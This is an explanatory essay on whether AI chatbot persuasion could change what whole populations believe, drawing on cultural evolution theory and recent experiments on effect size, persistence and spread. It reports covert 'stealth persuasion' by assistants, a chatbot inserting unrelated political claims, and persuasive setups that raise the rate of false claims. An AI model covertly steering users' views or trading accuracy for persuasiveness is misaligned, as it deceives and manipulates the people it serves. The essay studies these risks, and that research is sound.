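# When could AI-generated persuasion change what whole populations believe?

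## What does it take for messages to change a population's beliefs?

AI persuasion is the use of text that an artificial intelligence system writes to change what people believe or support. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, which learn to write by training on enormous collections of text. Several experiments since 2024 have shown that a chatbot instructed to persuade can change the mind of a person who talks with it. Judging whether such text could change what a whole country believes also requires research on how beliefs pass between people and why some of them last. That research is the study of cultural evolution, which is how the frequency of socially learned beliefs, practices and skills in a population changes over time.

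Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 adults in a town support a new tax and 600 oppose it. Support and opposition are two cultural variants, meaning alternative beliefs or practices that people can hold, and the town's state of opinion is the share of adults holding each. If thirty opponents and thirty supporters switch sides in a month, the shares stay the same. The shares can also change without any adult changing their mind, as children with different views from their grandparents grow up. Evidence that a message changes minds therefore covers only one of several processes that affect the shares.

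An advertising campaign might cause a temporary shift, raising support from 400 to 430 while it runs, with support falling back to 400 afterwards. A durable shift lasts after the messages stop, either because the people who changed their minds don't change back or because other people learn the new view from them. A shift can last over generations only if other people learn the new view.

The American South has long had more murders than the North. In *Culture Is Essential*, an excerpt from their book *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd report that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen trace the difference to a code of personal honor. Livestock herders settled much of the South when the law was weak there, and a reputation for violence deterred thieves. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, someone working with the researchers bumped into some participants and insulted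 them. Each participant then met a very large man walking straight at them down a narrow hall. Northerners stepped aside when he was six feet away, whether or not they had been insulted. Southerners stepped aside at nine feet if they had not been insulted and at three feet if they had. On this account, the code outlived the conditions that made it useful because each generation learned it from the one before.

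### Culture as a second inheritance

Richerson and Boyd helped found dual inheritance theory, which holds that people inherit both genes and culture, that each shapes the other, and that our habits of learning from others are partly evolved. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, dates the modern theory to two books that gave it a mathematical form, by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and by Boyd and Richerson in 1985. People get their genes only from their parents, but they also get culture from teachers, peers, books and strangers. A cultural variant that peers can pass to one another spreads faster than one that only parents hand down.

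The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes how Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modeled a fall in Italian birth rates in the nineteenth century, from about five children per woman to about two. Natural selection cannot explain the fall, since these women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman proposed that women picked up the preference for a small family from their peers and from their mothers' generation. In their model, small families would never have replaced large ones if women had simply adopted the most common family size around them. Women had to be willing to take up the new preference while it was still rare. Likewise, for messages to spread an unpopular belief, some learners must have a reason to prefer it before most of their neighbors do.

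Richerson and Boyd call this style of reasoning "population thinking." It starts from the rule by which individuals learn and works out what happens to the whole population when everyone follows it. For example, suppose each newcomer to the town hears two residents picked at random, adopts their view if they agree, and tosses a fair coin if they disagree. If support is at 40%, the newcomer hears two supporters 16% of the time and one supporter and one opponent 48% of the time, so the chance of becoming a supporter is 16% plus half of 48%, or 40%. Because this matches the existing level of support, if a campaign had pushed support to 43% and then stopped, it would on average stay at 43%.

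If the coin is weighted slightly, so that newcomers who hear both sides choose support 55 times in 100, support after one round of replacement is 16% plus 0.55 × 48%, or 42.4%. After ten rounds it is about 64%. Without any campaign, a preference too slight to notice in a single conversation has turned a minority into a clear majority.

In 1991, the philosopher Elliott Sober doubted that such models would help working social scientists much. Social scientists want to know why Italian women came to prefer two children to five, and the models assume that preference without explaining it. Richerson and Boyd replied that Sober was assuming we are all intuitively good at population thinking. The weighted coin supports their reply, but Sober's objection still holds, because the arithmetic doesn't explain why the coin is weighted. For AI persuasion, that explanation has to come from experiments on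 individuals.

### The habits by which people learn

The weighted coin represents a simple transmission bias, which is a tendency for people to learn from some people, or adopt some ideas, more than they would if they copied at random. "Bias" here is a statistical term, not a criticism. Three such biases matter most for what follows.

Content bias is a tendency to remember, believe or repeat an idea because of its content. For example, a rumor about worms in a restaurant's hamburgers spreads further than news of the restaurant's opening hours.

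Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the majority's belief or behavior with a probability greater than the majority's share. If six out of ten colleagues eat lunch at their desks, a newcomer who copied a random colleague would have a 60% chance of doing the same, while a conformist newcomer might have a 75% chance.

Prestige bias is a tendency to learn from people who already receive attention and deference from others, as when patients ask an admired surgeon where to invest their savings. Joseph Henrich and James Broesch found something similar in Fiji, where people were more likely to ask a man for advice about fishing if he was known as a good yam grower.

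Richerson and Boyd argue that evolution would have favored copying successful people because it is much easier to tell who has succeeded than which practices led to their success. Copying them works better than copying at random, even if it sometimes means copying their mistakes. Following the majority is useful for a similar reason, since a traveler who eats what the locals eat is less likely to eat something poisonous. However, the philosopher Tim Lewens thinks the case for conformist bias is weaker than it first looks, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people may acquire their learning habits from their culture, as they acquire its beliefs.

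Theorists of cultural attraction, who follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber, think that how a message changes in retelling matters at least as much as which messages people select. People who retell a story usually rebuild it from memory, which changes it. If many people change it in the same direction, a stable version emerges even though nobody passed it on faithfully. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard version of a folktale as an example.

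### Old habits and new voices

A habit that helps people in one environment can harm them in another. A taste for fatty food, for example, was useful when fat was scarce but can be harmful now that fatty food is cheap. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues make the same argument about learning on social media in *Algorithm mediated social learning in online social networks*, and call the problem "functional misalignment". People attend to prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information because doing so once helped them, and platforms amplify that information to hold users' attention. Prestige also stops being a good sign of success once people can fake it online, as Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* explains.

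According to the mismatch argument about AI, our learning habits arose when every voice belonged to a person, speaking took time, and bad advice could damage the speaker's reputation. If ten neighbors agreed, ten people had each thought the matter worth speaking about. A language model can produce ten agreeing voices with almost no effort, and none of them has a reputation to lose. People who still judge a claim by how many voices support it, or by how confident those voices sound, are then relying on cues that no longer indicate whether the claim is reliable.

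*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think that changing a population's beliefs may not take many bots. In one experiment, a small fraction of bots behaving at random markedly improved how well people on a network coordinated. In several mathematical models, a small share of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilize cooperation. Most of these models treat the artificial agents as independent of one another, whereas a single company or interest group may run a great many. But the results concern games in which players gain by matching or helping each other, and a voter gains nothing comparable by agreeing with a bot about a tax.

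Evidence also suggests that people are harder to fool than the mismatch argument implies. Acerbi (2023), in *Digital Culture*, points to a series of experiments in which participants used information from others too little, even when copying would have helped them. People also weigh prestige by its relevance to the task, and they consider whether claims are plausible and what motives speakers might have. Acerbi cites estimates that misinformation made up between 0.15% and 5% of what circulated on social media, though the underlying studies date from 2019 to 2021, before AI-written text was common. If Heyes is right that people learn how to learn, they may also adjust to artificial voices within years rather than over evolutionary time. The mismatch argument is therefore a reason to expect errors in a certain direction, but it provides no estimate of their size.

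### How AI text reaches people

Which habits come into play depends on how people receive the text. A one-off message, such as an article, advertisement or email, can reach millions cheaply, but it cannot respond to a reader's doubts as a persuasive dialogue can. In the first of two survey experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the median conversation about immigration had five turns and 258 words from the chatbot, which was instructed to listen, build rapport and respond to objections. People have to agree to such a conversation, however, and the researchers had recruited their participants for the purpose.

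A third route is automated accounts, which post on social media as if they were people. Their influence may come less from any one argument than from the impression that many people share a view.

The last route is through the ordinary answers of an assistant that people consult about recipes, homework or work emails. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were clumsy, and users noticed. In stealth persuasion, a general-purpose chatbot works its arguments into ordinary conversations more subtly, without announcing them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on registered voters in three American states in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their assistant argued against each user's position on a universal basic income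 (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation gave it an opening. For comparison, some of the other participants had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers measure persuasion by giving some people a persuasive message and comparing their attitudes with those of a control group. The persuasion effect is the average difference between the two groups, which researchers usually report in percentage points or standard deviations (SD). If 40% of the control group and 45% of the group that received the message support a policy, the effect is 5 percentage points. When people answer on a scale, researchers can report the effect in SD, a measure of how widely answers ordinarily spread around the average.

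In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD (0.49 points on a five-point scale), and eight weeks of the stealth treatment moved them by 0.034 SD (0.05 points). When the researchers treated one question as a vote for or against a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21% of the votes and the stealth treatment shifted 1%. The margin of error for the 1% runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the stealth treatment may have had no effect on that question.

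A shift in average opinion, measured in standard deviations (SD), doesn't translate into a fixed percentage of people changing sides. If opinion followed a bell curve and half the public were in favor, a shift of 0.36 SD would move about 14% of the public from one side to the other. If only a tenth were in favor at the start, it would move about 8%, because fewer people would be close to switching. Velez and colleagues observed a larger change, of 21 points, probably because they counted a supporter who moved one step to "neutral" as a lost vote.

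The way researchers report these numbers can mislead readers in two ways. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot moved attitudes to immigration by 0.363, but that figure is in scale points rather than standard deviations, so the effect is smaller than the 0.36 above. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each participant's prior view, so their average combines supporters moving down with opponents moving up. If a whole country received that treatment, the two movements would partly cancel. For a campaign that wanted more support for a basic income, the relevant figure is the effect on opponents, which was 0.22 SD for the open conversation.

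### From one conversation to a population

How much a message changes a population's beliefs depends on four quantities. The first is the effect per exposure, which most experiments measure. The second is exposure, the share of the population that receives and attends to the message. The third is persistence, the share of the initial effect that remains after a stated time. The fourth is onward transmission, the spread of the belief from persuaded people to others who never received the original message.

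Take a country of 10 million adults and a message that moves 5% of those who attend to it. If it reaches a fifth of the country, it persuades 100,000 people. If half of the effect is left after some months, 50,000 remain. If every five of those bring round one other person, the total is 60,000, or 0.6% of the country. The headline effect was 5 points and the population has moved by about half a point. (The figures are invented; the multiplication is the point.)

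The stealth experiment shows why exposure must be counted separately. Being in the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by that share gives an effect of 0.068 SD on the people the argument reached, which is about twice the average but still under a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Low exposure therefore explains part of the gap between the stealth and open results, and a weaker effect per exposure explains the rest. When Chen and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five weeks, 0.206 of the original 0.363 scale points remained, or 57%.

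Multiplying the quantities assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. Velez and colleagues note that users who bring up politics with a chatbot probably follow politics closely, and that such people seldom change their views. If the people who are easiest to reach are also the hardest to persuade, the product will be too high.

Onward transmission could increase a message's effect, whereas the first three quantities can only preserve or reduce it. If each convert won over more than one other person, the belief would keep spreading after the messages stopped. Whether this happens depends on the learning habits described above. Neither experiment measured onward transmission, since both recorded the attitudes of participants but not of the people they later talked to.

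## How strongly does AI persuade a person who listens?

Researchers have measured the effect of a single conversation far better than they have measured how many people AI persuasion reaches, how long its effects last or whether those people go on to persuade others. In a typical experiment, paid participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, discuss it by text with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate it again. In the largest experiments, the chatbots moved the average rating by around ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, which does not mean that ten percent of participants changed their minds.

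*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK. News reports often give 77,000 participants, but that number counts people again each time they took part. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

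### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points further. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added another 3.6. Reading a message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear gain from interaction in two American studies, but those were smaller and could easily have missed a gap of three points.

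Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Later training, which developers call post-training, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were about the same size. On the trend Hackenburg and colleagues fitted, a developer would need more than a hundred times the computing power to match that gain. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions. The March version also persuaded people more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger.

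The researchers also tried post-training to make the models more persuasive. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a given reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' baseline effect of 7.3 points, but only 0.6 points to that of the best commercial models. Training the open-source models to imitate the most successful past conversations had no measurable benefit. When its replies were selected by predicted effect, a small version of Llama, an open-source model, persuaded about as well as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group without much money or computing power could therefore build a chatbot nearly as persuasive as a leading company's.

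### Voters choosing between candidates

Views of a presidential candidate should be harder to change than views on policy, which many people hold only loosely. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other. The same design produced a gap of 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland before their 2025 elections.

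Each of these gaps combines two effects, because Lin and colleagues compared people whom one chatbot had pushed left with people whom another had pushed right. The gaps are therefore not directly comparable to the ten points from the British experiments, though they are similar in size. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points among those who talked with the chatbot supporting him, a one-sided change about half as large as the gaps.

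AI chatbots' effects on voters are large by the standards of election campaigning. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris when it talked about policy, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump.

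In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee worried that a drop from 100 to 98 in a committed voter's support doesn't matter, and asked how many people had switched. The results on vote choice partly address this concern, since the share of American participants who intended to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. However, these are stated intentions, which were not checked against actual votes.

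Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favorable than those whose chatbot argued against it. Strong opponents who heard the case for legalization ended up 14.8 points more favorable than a control group, while strong supporters who heard the case against it moved 5.6 points the other way. The groups were small, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But the contrast with the presidential race fits older research on human campaigning, in which voters changed their views more when they learned about candidates they had known little about.

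### Against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skilled person could do just as well as AI in the same few minutes, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Software matched each person with either an AI or a human persuader without revealing which. In the attitude experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy questions, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

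The researchers worked hard to find good human opponents. They began with ordinary crowd workers, then ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions and had about eight hours of paid research time. A later experiment added professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Everyone except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

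| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, see how far they had moved the other person in each of their own conversations, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. (The 4.1 in the table compares them with the AI's results in the second experiment alone. Calculated study by study, the debaters' deficit before coaching was 6.0.) The highest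 estimated effect for any of the 275 individual humans in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48% switched sides after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

The AI's lead depended on how fast and how much it wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and delayed its replies by 92 seconds, its lead over the coached champion debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

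That experiment changed length and delay together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The setting also favored the AI, because everyone typed and the software blocked copying and pasting, which kept debaters from inserting prepared passages. The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of them. But campaigns already send billions of text messages in an American election cycle, so the experiment did test a medium that real persuaders use.

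### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found that language models and humans were almost equally persuasive. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, which could easily be chance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported that models were more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade.

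The studies disagreed with one another, although their average was near zero. Hölbling and colleagues found that the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject area together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Three factors will usually fit the results of so few studies well, so the 82% is weak evidence on its own. Later experiments make it more believable because each of the three factors mattered there too. Two versions of one model differed in persuasiveness by more than three points, conversation was more persuasive than a written message by about as much, and AI persuasion had several times the effect on a ballot measure about psychedelics as on a presidential race.

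The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests another reason for the tie. When a person and a model each write one message of similar length, the AI can't write much more than the person, so it loses the advantage it had over the debaters. If enough of the earlier studies worked this way, their average is compatible with the 8.2-point lead over crowd workers.

### Many claims, little tailoring

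Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, public worry about digital persuasion has centered on microtargeting, or fitting a message to what the sender knows about each recipient. Language models should be good at this. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. But Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that a high rating is weaker evidence of persuasion than a changed opinion.

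When researchers measured opinions directly, tailoring added little. In the British experiments, some chatbots received the participant's starting position and reasons for it, and some had training that also used details such as age, education and party. On average, this information added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. In Poland, removing personalization cut the gap between the opposing chatbots by 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to quite different arguments, and these results suggest that on most issues they don't. Even without a profile, a chatbot can also respond to the concerns people reveal as they talk.

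Removing facts reduced persuasion far more. When Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the opposing sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

The British experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, drawn mostly from research on human persuasion. Telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) both did worse than that basic instruction, despite their good reputation among political scientists. Human canvassers may still use these techniques well, since a listener may not believe that a chatbot cares.

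On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a chatbot with the best combination of model, instruction and training they had tested. It moved people by 15.9 points, and people who had initially disagreed by 26.1. It made 22.5 claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6 across all conditions. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 points of its 6.5-point advantage over the average.

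The link between the number of claims and persuasion is partly correlational. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use evidence changes more about a text than the number of claims in it. The contest with human experts is a better test. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across the human and AI conditions together, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they could detect no remaining difference between humans and machines.

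They fitted that relationship to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same amount. Based on the figures for the slowed-down AI, a doubling added about 2.6 points. Going from 10 claims to 20 would then add as much as going from 20 to 40, which means each extra claim would add less than the one before.

Nobody yet knows why extra claims persuade, and the experiments do not separate the possible explanations. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This would be an instance of the mismatch argument, because a person who can produce 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour has usually studied the subject, but a language model can do it for any position it is told to defend.

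### More claims, more false ones

Most of what the chatbots claimed was true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the British experiments, and it rated 81% of them accurate. They had first confirmed that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use plenty of information and 78% of the time under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

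David Rand, who worked on both the British experiments and the election studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones, Waldron reports. The falsehoods do not seem to help it persuade. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

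Falsehoods did not seem to make the AI less persuasive either. In the contest with human experts, how strongly people suspected their partner of lying was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). A campaign that cared only about persuading people would therefore have little reason to check its chatbot's facts, at least until someone else started checking them.

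In the election studies the errors also fell unevenly. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

### What this implies for short posts

If much of the AI's persuasive effect comes from how much it says, the ten-point effects should not carry over to a social media post. Even the slowed-down AI wrote about 350 words over six turns, and the written messages in the British experiments ran to 200 words. A 40-word post has room for one or two claims. None of these experiments tested a single post that short, but the relationship between claims and persuasion suggests that its effect would be a small fraction of a conversation's.

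A person may see hundreds of such posts in a month. Their effects may not add up the way those of claims in one conversation seem to, because someone reading a feed is not following an argument and can scroll past. Short posts might instead persuade through repetition or by making a view look widely held, and an experiment with a single chatbot cannot detect either effect.

### From opinion to action

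Changing someone's answer on a survey is easier than getting them to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, so in the second experiment about one person in five signed who otherwise would not have.

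Giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for raising support for a petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Across versions of the chatbot, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. There were only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative.

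The chatbot changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who already had. Much of the increase in signatures therefore came from getting sympathizers to act. This barely changes the share of people who hold a view, but it makes the view more visible to everyone else.

In the last part of the contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI, which concentrated on what a donation would achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. The AI's effect was three times as large, but the difference was less than 15 pence a person. Participants were also giving away money they had only just received, so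 the result is a poor guide to how they would respond if asked for a monthly donation from their own bank accounts.

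## How long do the changed beliefs last?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes within minutes of the conversation. In the few that surveyed the same people again later, results ranged from nearly all of the effect remaining after two months to little or none remaining after nine weeks.

### What the follow-ups found

The most persistent effect is on belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages, while a control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. Of the 774 people in this experiment, 631 answered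 again after ten days and 529 after two months. The estimated change between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3. Participants also became less convinced of other conspiracy theories they had believed but not discussed, and two months later their belief in those was still 5.3 points lower than the control group's.

Changes in attitudes to policies and candidates faded much faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some of their British participants again after a month, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The highest figure for a policy is the 57% that Chen and colleagues found for immigration after five weeks. Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect in the election studies remained after a month. A third of the 2.9-point gap between the American groups would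 be about one point.

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can protect people against a false claim before they hear it, which psychologists call prebunking. Shortly before the 2024 US election, 5,432 registered voters either talked with a chatbot or read an AI-written article. For the treatment group, the chatbot or article rebutted rumors about ineligible voters or about dead people on the voter rolls. Everyone then read real articles that spread those rumors. Afterward, the treatment group's belief in the rumors was 0.32 points lower than the control group's on an 11-point scale. One to three weeks later, after the election, 4,385 (81%) answered again, and the difference was 0.20 points.

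The most detailed record of changed beliefs fading comes from a side-experiment that Velez and colleagues ran in July 2026, before their main study of stealth persuasion. They paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. While the assistant was under these instructions, the two groups differed by 0.168 SD on a set of five questions. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in four further weekly surveys, and after about nine weeks it was 0.027 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Of the 4,423 people assigned to the two versions, between 2,326 and 2,922 answered each survey.

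| Trial | What people rated | Time to follow-up | Share of first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory they believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Linegar and colleagues | False election rumors | 1 to 3 weeks | 63% |
| Velez and colleagues, side-experiment | Effects of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| The same | The same | 9 weeks | 16%, possibly none |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
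| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation | British policies | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, written message | British policies | 1 month | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | 1 month | About a third |

### Why some effects fade and others don't

The difference between the conspiracy experiment and the British experiments could come from who took the follow-up surveys. If people who had returned to their old beliefs were less willing to take another survey, the effect would look more persistent than it was. By two months, about 32% of participants in the conspiracy experiment had dropped out, in similar proportions from both groups. In the treatment group, those who dropped out had initially believed their theories about as strongly as those who stayed. Costello and colleagues also recalculated the effect assuming that everyone missing from the follow-up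 had fully returned to their original beliefs, and 12.7 points remained. But that calculation counts only 14% of participants as missing. With 32% missing, the same assumption would leave about 11.4 of the original 16.8 points, or 68%. That is well above the share of the effect that lasted in the British experiments, where the researchers compared the same people's answers at both times, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

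The kind of belief involved is a more plausible explanation. Someone's belief that the government staged a particular event may rest on three or four pieces of evidence, and a good rebuttal of that evidence remains sound. An opinion on immigration also depends on values, party loyalty and recent news, so a chatbot's arguments are only one influence among many. The social media experiment gives this idea modest support. The assistant made participants less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and 56% of that effect remained after eight weeks, compared with 35% for the five questions together. The assistant never detectably changed their views on banning children under 16 from social media. But the estimates for single questions are imprecise, and the changes in the other beliefs about harm faded even though those beliefs are factual too, so whether a belief is factual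 can't be the whole explanation.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the effect they found lasted because participants had thought hard about the arguments. They draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing psychological theory that people keep a new attitude longer if they reached it by weighing evidence than if they relied on a superficial cue such as the speaker's appearance. Their chatbot answered each person's own reasons for believing, which might well encourage that kind of thought.

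In the British experiments, the effects of a conversation faded faster than those of a written message, the opposite of what we would expect if deeper engagement made persuasion last. Among people who answered both surveys, a conversation with GPT-4o moved attitudes by 8.8 points at first and 3.2 points a month later, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.1 points and then 3.0, so almost all of the conversation's advantage had gone. The conversations were about as long as those on conspiracy theories (around nine minutes, compared with eight), so time spent talking doesn't explain the difference between the two studies either.

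The extra agreement after a conversation may be partly politeness, or it may come from hearing many claims that people soon forget. A campaign aiming to change opinion a month from now would gain little from persuading people to chat, because a short text does nearly as well and it is much easier to get people to read one. The margin of error on each one-month figure is between 1.0 and 1.5 points, so conversation could still have a modest lasting advantage.

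### When the other side replies

After people are persuaded, they may hear opposing arguments again, and how often could differ greatly from one topic to another. The trials seldom recorded what participants read or heard between surveys. A British adult will probably hear more about taxes or immigration within the month, but someone who has given up an unusual conspiracy theory may not hear it defended again unless they seek it out. In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues found that the conversation made people more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Anyone who did so would hear fewer arguments for the theory, but the researchers measured only intentions and did not follow this second group over time.

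The prebunking trial deliberately included an opposing message, the rumor articles. Immediately after reading them, the control group had moved 0.19 points toward believing the rumors and the treatment group 0.13 points away. Participants also experienced a much larger influence, the election result. Before the vote, the AI material had raised confidence in the accuracy of the national count by 0.163 points. Afterwards the difference was 0.077 points and no longer statistically significant. Supporters of a winning candidate usually become more confident in the count, and between the two surveys Republicans' confidence rose by about a point relative to other voters'.

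Linegar and colleagues argue that this swing hid the effect of the AI material. That may be right, but a swing that raised both groups equally would not change the difference between them, only make it harder to detect. The news might also have replaced the arguments people had relied on before the vote. The margin of error around 0.077 includes both zero and the original effect, so we can't tell from this trial whether confidence faded.

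Before anyone tested a chatbot, research on political campaigns had found that persuasion often fades quickly. In 2006 the campaign of the governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues choose at random when television advertisements would start in each area and how many would run. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect soon disappeared. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on how people vote in American general elections. Contact long before election day sometimes changed preferences measured immediately afterward, but the change faded.

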